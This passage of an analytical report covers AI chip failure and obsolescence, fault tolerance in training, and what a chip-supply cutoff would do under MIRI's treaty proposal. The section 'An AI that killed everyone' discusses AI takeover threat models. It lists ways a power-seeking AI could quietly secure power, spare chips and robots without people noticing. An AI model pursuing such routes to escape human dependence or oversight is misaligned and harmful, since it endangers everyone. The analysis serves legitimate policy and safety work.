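Interruptions wasted a lot of training time even at this size. The *Beam Model Technical Report* records 103 recoveries, or one every 4.7 hours of the run. The job typically took 9.7 minutes to complete its first new step, then another half hour or so to get back to 90% of its normal speed. In 19 cases it crashed again before it had fully sped up. Goodput for the whole run was 77%, and slow steps after restarts cut the average speed by about a seventh. With both losses, the chips did about two-thirds of the training they could have done without stopping. Reflection fixed several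 problems at once late in the run, and goodput rose from 73% to 92% for the last fifth of the steps.

The chips in a smaller pretraining run are coupled just as tightly, but there are fewer of them to fail. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, and training A.X K2 took only 512 chips. At Beam's rate of one restart per 29,000 chip-hours, a run on 512 chips would stop about every two days. Methods that let groups of chips train independently, such as Decoupled DiLoCo, would loosen the coupling.

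### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, adapted DeepSeek-V4 models to operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. The team continued pretraining on text from the field and then fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples. One fine-tuning run used 128 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and finished all 800 steps. Average test scores rose from 60.5% to 71.8% for the smaller model, V4-Flash, and from 70.2% to 77.3% for V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

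Fine-tuning every weight couples the chips as tightly as pretraining does and requires them to hold the full training state. At 16 bytes per parameter, V4-Pro's state takes 25.6 terabytes, which would fill 320 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* reports that a team including Huawei used at least 1,000 Ascend chips on this model. A project with fewer chips could move part of the state to ordinary server memory, as Yuan and colleagues did, and accept slower training. Fine-tuning processes much less data than pretraining, so a slow run might still finish in a reasonable time.

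Distillation trains one model to imitate another, or to imitate the best of its own answers. The Shenzhen team produced some of its examples this way. Reflection used distillation to merge several specialised versions of Beam. The merged model wrote answers, and the specialised models supplied their probabilities for each token as a target. Writing the answers is inference, which any working replica can do, so only the weight updates need a coupled group.

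### Why reinforcement learning resembles inference

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Each attempt, or rollout, is inference. A replica writes text, may run a command in a test environment and read the result, and continues until it finishes. The replicas work on different attempts and don't exchange results. A separate group of chips, the trainer, collects the finished attempts, computes gradients in lockstep and sends new weights to the replicas.

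Older systems alternate the same chips between generating attempts and training on them. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that generation took up to 83.1% of the time in reasoning tasks. Much of that was waiting, because some attempts are ten times as long as the typical one and most chips sit idle until the last one ends.

Newer systems often generate attempts and train on them continuously, using separate chips for each job. In *Miles v0.1* (2026), replicas pause only to install new weights, and the trainer uses whichever attempts are ready. Some attempts therefore come from slightly outdated weights, which can slow learning if the lag is too long. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which trained a model to operate computers, capped the lag at four updates.

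Generation is often most of the work, but the division of chips between generation and training varies a lot. Reflection used 3.9 to 5.4 generating chips for each training chip, so about 1,600 to 2,100 of its 10,500 chips updated weights. *Qwen-CUA* divided its chips equally. *SCALECUA* (2026), another computer-use project, used 16 of its 64 chips for generation. It cut long attempts into segments for training, and shorter segments meant more work for the trainer and less for the replicas.

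| Training | Chips | Duration | Chip-days | Chips updating weights together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 pretraining | more than 50,000 | | millions | up to the whole cluster |
| Beam pretraining | 6,144 | 22 days | 135,000 | 6,144 |
| A.X K2 pretraining | 512 | 70 days | 36,000 | 512 |
| Beam reinforcement learning | about 10,500 | about 4 weeks | 290,000 | about 1,600–2,100 |
| Qwen-CUA reinforcement learning | 512 | 5 days | 2,600 | 256 |
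| DeepSeek-V4 fine-tuning | 128 | 800 steps | | 128 |

Chip-days are only a rough comparison because the chips differ in speed. But Beam used the same kind of chip for both stages, and its reinforcement learning took more than twice as many chip-days as its pretraining. Sheng and colleagues report that xAI scaled a reinforcement learning job to 200,000 chips. Much cheaper runs can also be useful. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) puts the cost of turning DeepSeek's V3 into its reasoning model R1 at under $300,000. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, that would pay for at most about six days on 1,000 chips.

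### When a chip fails during reinforcement learning

The effect of a chip failure depends on what the chip was doing. In Beam's system, a failure in the trainer restarts the whole job, but a failure in a replica does not. About 16% of all failures were in the trainer. When one large fault took down several 72-chip racks, the run lost only about 7% of the groups of attempts in one batch.

That 16% is close to the trainer's share of the chips, which was 16–20%, so training doesn't seem to have been much harder on the hardware than generating attempts. By contrast, *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) cites more than 3,000 interruptions a week on a 100,000-chip training cluster and 8.8 on a 4,000-chip inference cluster, which is about 14 times as many per chip for training. But those are separate clusters, and their operators may have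 counted failures differently. Beam's figures are the better comparison because both groups ran on the same hardware in the same job.

Chen and colleagues' system, RobustRL, also keeps the replicas working during a trainer failure. All the trainer's machines restart, but the replicas continue their attempts with the weights they have. The trainer saves its weights after every step. This adds little time, because each save blocks the trainer for less than five seconds and a step of reinforcement learning can last minutes or hours.

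In a test of RobustRL, the trainer was killed about ten times during a 100-step run. The test trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics, which is tiny by frontier standards. RobustRL spent over 80% of its time on effective work, compared with 60% for ByteDance's method of restarting the whole job. The gap in useful work was probably larger, because the measure counts repeated attempts as effective time.

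RobustRL also uses the generating machines as spares. If a machine in the trainer breaks, the system stops one generating replica and moves its machine into the trainer. This works only if the machines are of the same type and in the same datacenter. For an isolated project, this would be a good way to keep the tightly coupled group complete. Each dead chip would make the system generate attempts a little more slowly, but training could continue.

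The trainer can shrink too. Reflection resized it during the run, using five configurations, without losing any training state. If half of the 10,500 chips had died, Reflection could in principle have divided the rest in the same proportions and finished in about eight weeks. At 16 bytes per parameter, Beam's training state would fit on about 100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting activations. The project would also need at least one replica to generate attempts, and at that size the full run would take many years.

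Failed replicas can still cause delays. In *Belayer*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured about 30 seconds to detect a failed replica, 38.5 seconds to rebuild it and tens of seconds more to regenerate the lost text. In one of their tests, a replica failure added 8.72% to training time with ordinary recovery but 1.16% with a standby program ready to take over.

The test environments run on ordinary computers, and failures there can distort training as well as delay it. When Zhou and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 0.5%, about 9% of attempts were affected, because each attempt involves many actions. In one case, the environment ran out of memory, and the model mistook the error message for a problem in the code it was supposed to fix and searched in the wrong place. If the trainer uses such an attempt, the model learns from the effects of a server fault. Beam's environments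 ran on more than 20 clusters in four regions, so an isolated project would have to maintain many ordinary servers as well as its AI chips.

### Keeping an ability and keeping up

A project that can still pretrain may fall far behind. If it started with Beam's 6,144 chips and lost 9% a year, it would have 62% left after five years. Repeating Beam's 20 days of pretraining would then take just over a month. The project would have lost little in absolute terms, but its new model would be no better than the five-year-old one.

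Suppose a rival starts with the same number of chips as the project and doubles its computing power every year. After five years, the rival has 32 times its original computing power and about 52 times as much as the project. Even if the project had lost no chips, the rival would still have 32 times as much, so the rival's growth matters far more in this example than the broken chips.

Epoch AI has measured how long chip designs stay in use at the frontier, from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Among five designs starting with Nvidia's V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5.

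A chip design's time at the frontier measures obsolescence rather than breakage, because developers stop using a design for their largest runs when they can buy something faster, even if every old chip still works. Amazon reportedly still has all its A100 servers in service, but Epoch AI assumes that the A100's time at the frontier is over. In Epoch AI's wider set of notable models, developers were still training on one design 6.5 years after its release.

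The median of 3.9 years is also uncertain because it comes from only five designs. It excludes designs that developers had used for a frontier model in the previous seven months, and omitting these designs, which were still in use, could make the median too short. But the delay between finishing a model and publishing it makes each lifespan slightly too long.

An isolated project with a leading cluster of brand-new chips might therefore stay near the frontier for up to about four years. If its chips were already two years old at the cutoff, it might have two years. It could also fall behind sooner, because other developers can keep an old design competitive by buying more chips of that design, which an isolated project can't do.

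#### Better algorithms

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, so a project could train better models even as its stock of chips shrinks. If the computation needed halved every year, then after five years the project's remaining 62% of chips could do the work of about 20 of its original clusters. But if its rival used the same algorithms, the rival would still have 52 times as much computing power.

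Some of the possible savings are large. Thanks to its mixture-of-experts design, Beam takes about a seventeenth as much computation per token to train as Llama 405B, though the two models differ in too many other ways for this to show how much computation equal quality would take. *SLAI T-Rex* shows more clearly what software can do on fixed hardware. Rearranging the work and rewriting slow parts of the code raised the share of the chips' peak speed used to train V4-Pro from 11.67% to 34.22%. A project that achieved the same improvement could lose about two-thirds of its chips and still train as fast as before. But it could make this gain only once, and a well-run cluster has less waste to remove.

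Finding new algorithms also takes chips. Reflection tested proposed changes on a series of smaller models, from about 300 million active parameters up to 6 billion, before using them in Beam. It generally needed an efficiency gain of more than 5% to distinguish a real improvement from noise. An isolated project would have to divide its remaining chips among such experiments, full training runs and serving users.

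A project that is losing chips could avoid some pretraining by downloading other developers' models. Meituan, for example, released LongCat-2.0's weights under a licence that lets others use and modify them. A project that could no longer pretrain a model like this might still fine-tune one, if it had enough memory to hold it. As long as developers kept publishing better models that fit in its memory, the project could keep improving its best model after its own pretraining had stopped.

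### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips

In 2025, DeepSeek reportedly had chips that worked for inference but not for training. According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model*, which cites the *Financial Times*, Chinese officials encouraged the company to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) gives much the same account, but both articles rely on three anonymous sources, probably the same people, so they don't independently confirm each other.

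According to the reports, the causes were unstable performance, slow links between chips and the limits of CANN, Huawei's software toolkit. The first two do much more harm to a synchronous run than to separate replicas, which would help explain why the chips were still useful for inference. Immature software affects both training and inference, though Huawei's engineers had more success with inference.

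The episode is only partial evidence about attrition, because none of the reported causes was a permanent loss of chips and DeepSeek had the manufacturer's engineers on site. An isolated project with Nvidia chips would instead have mature software and fast links but a falling number of working parts. DeepSeek's experience still shows that a stock of chips can be good enough for inference but not for training. The same could become true of an ageing cluster if its chips or links became unreliable.

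Training on Chinese chips has advanced considerably since then. By October 2025, Hugging Face had reported that Baidu continued pretraining a model on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips. When DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, Huawei said that its chips had been used for part of V4-Flash's training. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips, according to the Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*.

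Communication between chips was one of the remaining problems in the Shenzhen team's work on V4-Pro. Before the team's improvements, it took 52% of the processing time they measured. Most of that time went to combining results across chips and passing data between pipeline stages. Even after news of post-training on Ascend chips, Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at inference but struggling with training.

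LongCat-2.0 is the strongest evidence that these problems can be overcome. Meituan pretrained it entirely on Chinese chips and never had to roll the run back to an earlier state. The Next Web's *China's Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips* quotes Meituan calling it the first trillion-parameter model to complete both training and inference on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips. So with better engineering, chips that are at first good only for inference may become usable for training. An isolated project could improve its software in the same way, but it couldn't replace chips that failed.

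DeepSeek still uses Ascend chips mainly for inference. In December 2026 it released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on them (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). It now plans to try training again. Li (2026) says in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that the newer Ascend 950 will be the main training hardware for its next model. Shan and Patel (2026) expect in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that the company will rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, possibly by 2027.

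## What would cutting off a project's chip supply achieve, and how soon?

A project that lost its chip supply would fall well behind its rivals within a few years, because they would keep adding chips. It would probably take much longer to lose the ability to run the models it already had. Several arguments in AI policy depend on hardware failing over time, and some of them don't distinguish between a project falling behind its rivals and losing the ability to run its existing models.

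### Countries outside a treaty

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. Members would move their chips to monitored sites, limit training, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that don't join. One objection is that a country could stay out and build superintelligence itself. Part of MIRI's answer is that chips break with use and become obsolete with age, so the stock of useful chips in those countries would gradually shrink.

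MIRI doesn't say how fast chips fail or become obsolete, but obsolescence is far faster. Reasonably well-cooled chips probably fail permanently at a rate of 1–4% a year for about their first five years. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. About four years after a generation of chips appears, that generation and all older ones together tend to provide less than half of the total, even if none of them has failed.

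Suppose a country loses a fraction d of its chips each year while the world's computing power grows by a factor g. After t years, its share of the world total is

((1 − d)/g)ᵗ

times what it was at the start. The table uses d = 0.04 and g = 2.3. The last column shows how much more the country could get out of training if algorithms also improved threefold a year, the historical rate that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use in the full text of MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

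| Years after the cutoff | Chips still working | Share of world computing power, relative to the start | Effective training power, with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 42% | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 88% | 7% | 24 times |
| 5 | 82% | 1.3% | 198 times |

On a logarithmic scale, breakage accounts for only about 5% of the fall in the country's share. Even at a loss of 9% a year, it would account for about 10%.

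However, a falling share doesn't make a country any less able to train a dangerous model. An old chip does as many calculations as before, no matter how many newer chips other countries own. Scher and colleagues explain that a treaty must track down existing chips because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A working treaty would also stop its members from training larger models, so the outside country would be using its old chips to catch up with a fixed target.

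After a cutoff, the number of chips a project has falls only as chips break, which happens slowly. A stock of 100,000 H100s could train the dense trillion-parameter model from the earlier calculations in about 28 days. After ten years of losing 4% of the chips each year, the same run would take 42 days. Wear-out could make the stock shrink much faster, but nobody knows when it would begin for these chips. Algorithms that improved by just over 4% a year would offset the 4% annual losses.

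MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to cancel the treaty members' advantage in computing power. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. MIRI's proposal would therefore also restrict research, including by making it illegal for members' citizens to help with banned work abroad.

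For training, the proposal works mainly by stopping countries from getting many chips. A country with 1,000 H100s would need nearly eight years for the dense run, even if no chip ever broke. This approach doesn't apply to countries that already have large stocks, and MIRI says it is vital that they join.

The effect on inference is mostly economic. MIRI argues that countries without many advanced chips couldn't run the best models at a competitive cost. That would make it hard to sell AI services abroad, but a government could still run models for its own use at a higher cost.

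A draft treaty published online with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, contains the same confusion about lifespans. The treaty's notes recommend looser rules for selling chips to members than for selling chipmaking equipment, because chips typically last only a few years while a factory can keep producing them. Equipment is the greater long-term concern, but "a few years" describes how long chips stay competitive better than how long they work. If 4% of chips failed each year, a country that bought chips as a member and then withdrew would still have 82% of them working five years later.

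### An AI that killed everyone

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that a powerful AI that killed every human without warning would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants and replace the parts that break. It says that GPUs last about 5–7 years and that making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, much of which depends on skills that engineers learn on the job and never write down.

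The AI might be clever enough to do all this work itself, but it couldn't be sure without trying. AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI practising semiconductor manufacturing much more easily than one lying about its goals. The AI would also find it difficult to persuade or force the necessary workers to cooperate, since they are spread around the world. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so cares about surviving. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without such goals might kill everyone anyway, though it would also have less reason to seek power.

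In a comment on the AI Impacts post, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that a power-seeking AI would need people for some time, and thinks the interesting question is how long. But he objects that the post doesn't help answer it, because it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions. He suggests asking how someone with the influence of, say, a finance chief at a medium-sized tech company could help an AI keep running without humans. People might realistically give AIs that much influence in the next decade or two.

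Byrnes doesn't list the solutions in his comment, but some are easy to think of. A finance chief could approve solar panels and batteries for a datacenter, a warehouse of spare chips, and an investment in robots, and none of these would look much like an AI practising to replace humanity.

The 5–7 year figure is the weakest part of AI Impacts' argument, because an average lifespan is a poor guide to when the last useful chips would fail. Suppose the world had 10 million AI chips. That is probably too low, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. With the wear-out curve from the earlier calculations, half would fail within 5.3 years, but 320, enough for one large inference group, would still work after 13 years. Keeping most of the chips switched off as spares could make the supply last much longer.

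Electricity is a more immediate problem, because without operators most power grids would probably fail long before most of the chips did. An AI with its own power supply and some capable robots would avoid that problem, and would then have years to learn how to make chips. AI Impacts is right that killing everyone would be a huge risk for an AI that hadn't prepared. Its argument is much less reassuring about an AI that had prepared, and not reassuring at all about one that took control and kept people alive to do the work.

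### When AI could do without people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, has proposed that this protection would end once there is a self-sufficient AI population. In a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines this as AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. She thinks such a population could exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

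Cotra expects the companies that make AI and chips to automate their own work as soon as they can, because it would make production faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees strongly. In his debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he gives AI self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10–20%. He argues that robots' hands are still much worse than human ones, and that a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't economical. He also argues that automation tends to leave the last 1% of each job to people, and that this work is scattered everywhere. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, someone has to be at that mine.

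They also disagree about how hard it would be to replace unwritten knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating chip production is profitable. She argues that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks very advanced AI might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines.

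An isolated country wouldn't need fully self-sufficient AI, because it would still have people. Lee thinks AI could run a society by directing workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. With that help, a large country might rebuild a chip industry well before Cotra's milestone. But to make the most advanced chips, it would still need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

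Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to track that number, because if it fell to a few thousand, an AI could get by with a small group of willing or coerced helpers. It would also help judge how long a cutoff could last, because the fewer specialists chip production needs, the easier it is for an isolated country to find or train them.

### What running old models is worth

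An isolated project that stopped training could still do a lot of work. With 100,000 chips, it could run 12,500 copies of a model that fits on one eight-chip server. If each copy handled 20 tasks at once, the project could work on 250,000 tasks at a time. After ten years of losing 4% of its chips a year, it could still work on about 166,000, as long as technicians could combine the surviving chips into complete servers.

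Some of that work could go into using the chips more efficiently. Cotra suggests that a self-sufficient AI population would start by distilling itself into smaller models and making its code more efficient, to fit more copies on the same hardware. Software that doubled the number of tasks per chip would make up for 17 years of losses at 4% a year. Cotra expects these gains to run out eventually, after which growth would require more hardware.

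The models could also do research, including on how to train better models with less computation, so it is risky to treat inference as harmless. Scher and colleagues focus their treaty on training but warn that this is enough only if governments act before anyone trains a sufficiently dangerous model. If an existing model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control inference too, which would take more invasive measures.

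Earning money is harder. MIRI suggests that treaty members ban imports of AI services from countries outside the treaty, so the project might have to rely on domestic customers. It could use its models to write software or automate office work at home, and to spread propaganda abroad. An older model could write millions of personalized messages, although a more capable one might persuade more people.

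How useful all this is depends on the model the project has when the cutoff comes. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A project stuck with a model at that level could improve it with fine-tuning and better tools, but would still need people to check and direct much of the work.

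### What the project would lose

Cutting off a project's chip supply would mainly stop its computing power from growing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If a rival started with the same computing power as the project and grew as fast as OpenAI, it would have about 16 times as much as the project after two years.

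The gap would open fastest in inference, even though that is the ability a project would keep longest. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks using tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Its inference measure includes memory and the links between chips as well as chip speed. At those rates, if a project kept every chip but added none for a year, its share of the world's agentic inference capacity would fall to 22% of what it had been, and its share of raw computing power to 38%.

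The project would also find it harder to gain new abilities. It could still get some from fine-tuning and downloaded models, but it would have little chance of being first to an ability that needed a much larger training run. This disadvantage would mostly disappear if the rest of the world had stopped such runs under a treaty.

### The project's options and the outsiders' replies

A project that expected a cutoff could stockpile chips. Keeping 100,000 in service for ten years would take about 40,000 spares at a loss of 4% a year, or 10,000 at 1%, if chips in storage don't fail. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 40,000 would cost about $1.25 billion. The project would also need spare switches, power units and cooling pumps. Stockpiling would protect the project well against breakage, but its chips would still become obsolete.

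Outsiders would have their best chance of stopping a project before its chips were delivered. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests having intelligence agencies track spending on chips, raw materials and other datacenter parts. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, because only a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends closing gaps in US chip controls and strengthening controls on chipmaking equipment.

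If the stock became too small for a large training run, the project could move chips from inference. If half its chips were serving users, switching them all to training would postpone the end of large runs by 17 years, assuming the project lost 4% of its chips a year. With the wear-out curve, a project that started with 100,000 chips and needed 30,000 for training would gain only about a year and a half. In either case, the project would have to shut down its services during the run.

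Under MIRI's treaty, inspectors would check whether members' chips were doing training or inference, but they would have no access to a country that didn't join. Other countries would have to rely on informants and intelligence to monitor it. IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the monitored country's cooperation. A sudden drop in the project's public services might also be a clue to how its chips were being used.

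Running the chips at lower speeds and temperatures might make them last longer, as Titan's record suggests. But suppose that running at 80% of full speed halved chip losses from 4% to 2% a year. The slower stock would do less work each year than a full-speed stock for about the first 11 years, and more after that. Running slowly therefore makes sense for a project that wants to keep a model going for decades, but not for one in a race. Outsiders could respond by continuing to build newer chips. If they were worried about an existing model, though, they would gain nothing by waiting, and would have to restrict spare parts or target the hardware itself.

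The project could also rent chips abroad through the cloud, hire foreign researchers, or train its models on the answers of better foreign ones, which is called distillation. Treaty members could monitor rented chips or refuse to rent them to outsiders. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute most to frontier AI or chipmaking. IFP wants the US government to help companies stop rivals from distilling their models without permission.

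Training early is probably the project's best option, and a cutoff would do almost nothing to prevent it. The dense trillion-parameter run would take 28 days on 100,000 H100s, and at a loss rate of 4% a year, the project would lose about 0.3% of them in that time. It could then run the finished model for years. Announcing a cutoff in advance might encourage early training, since the project would have more working chips now than at any later time. MIRI worries about such a "dash for the finish line", partly because other countries might abandon the treaty and join the race if they doubted they could stop it.

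MIRI proposes using force if necessary, escalating from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. A member that withdraws would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, and would still face these measures if it tried to build superintelligence. The plan depends on noticing the training run in time and being willing to risk a conflict over it.

A slower but safer approach would be to get rid of the chips beforehand. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country that broke the treaty might take a decade or more to build what it needed. They chose to leave monitored chips in use so that people keep the benefits of today's AI. They accept that this would let a country start a dangerous run much sooner, and rely on inspectors to catch it.
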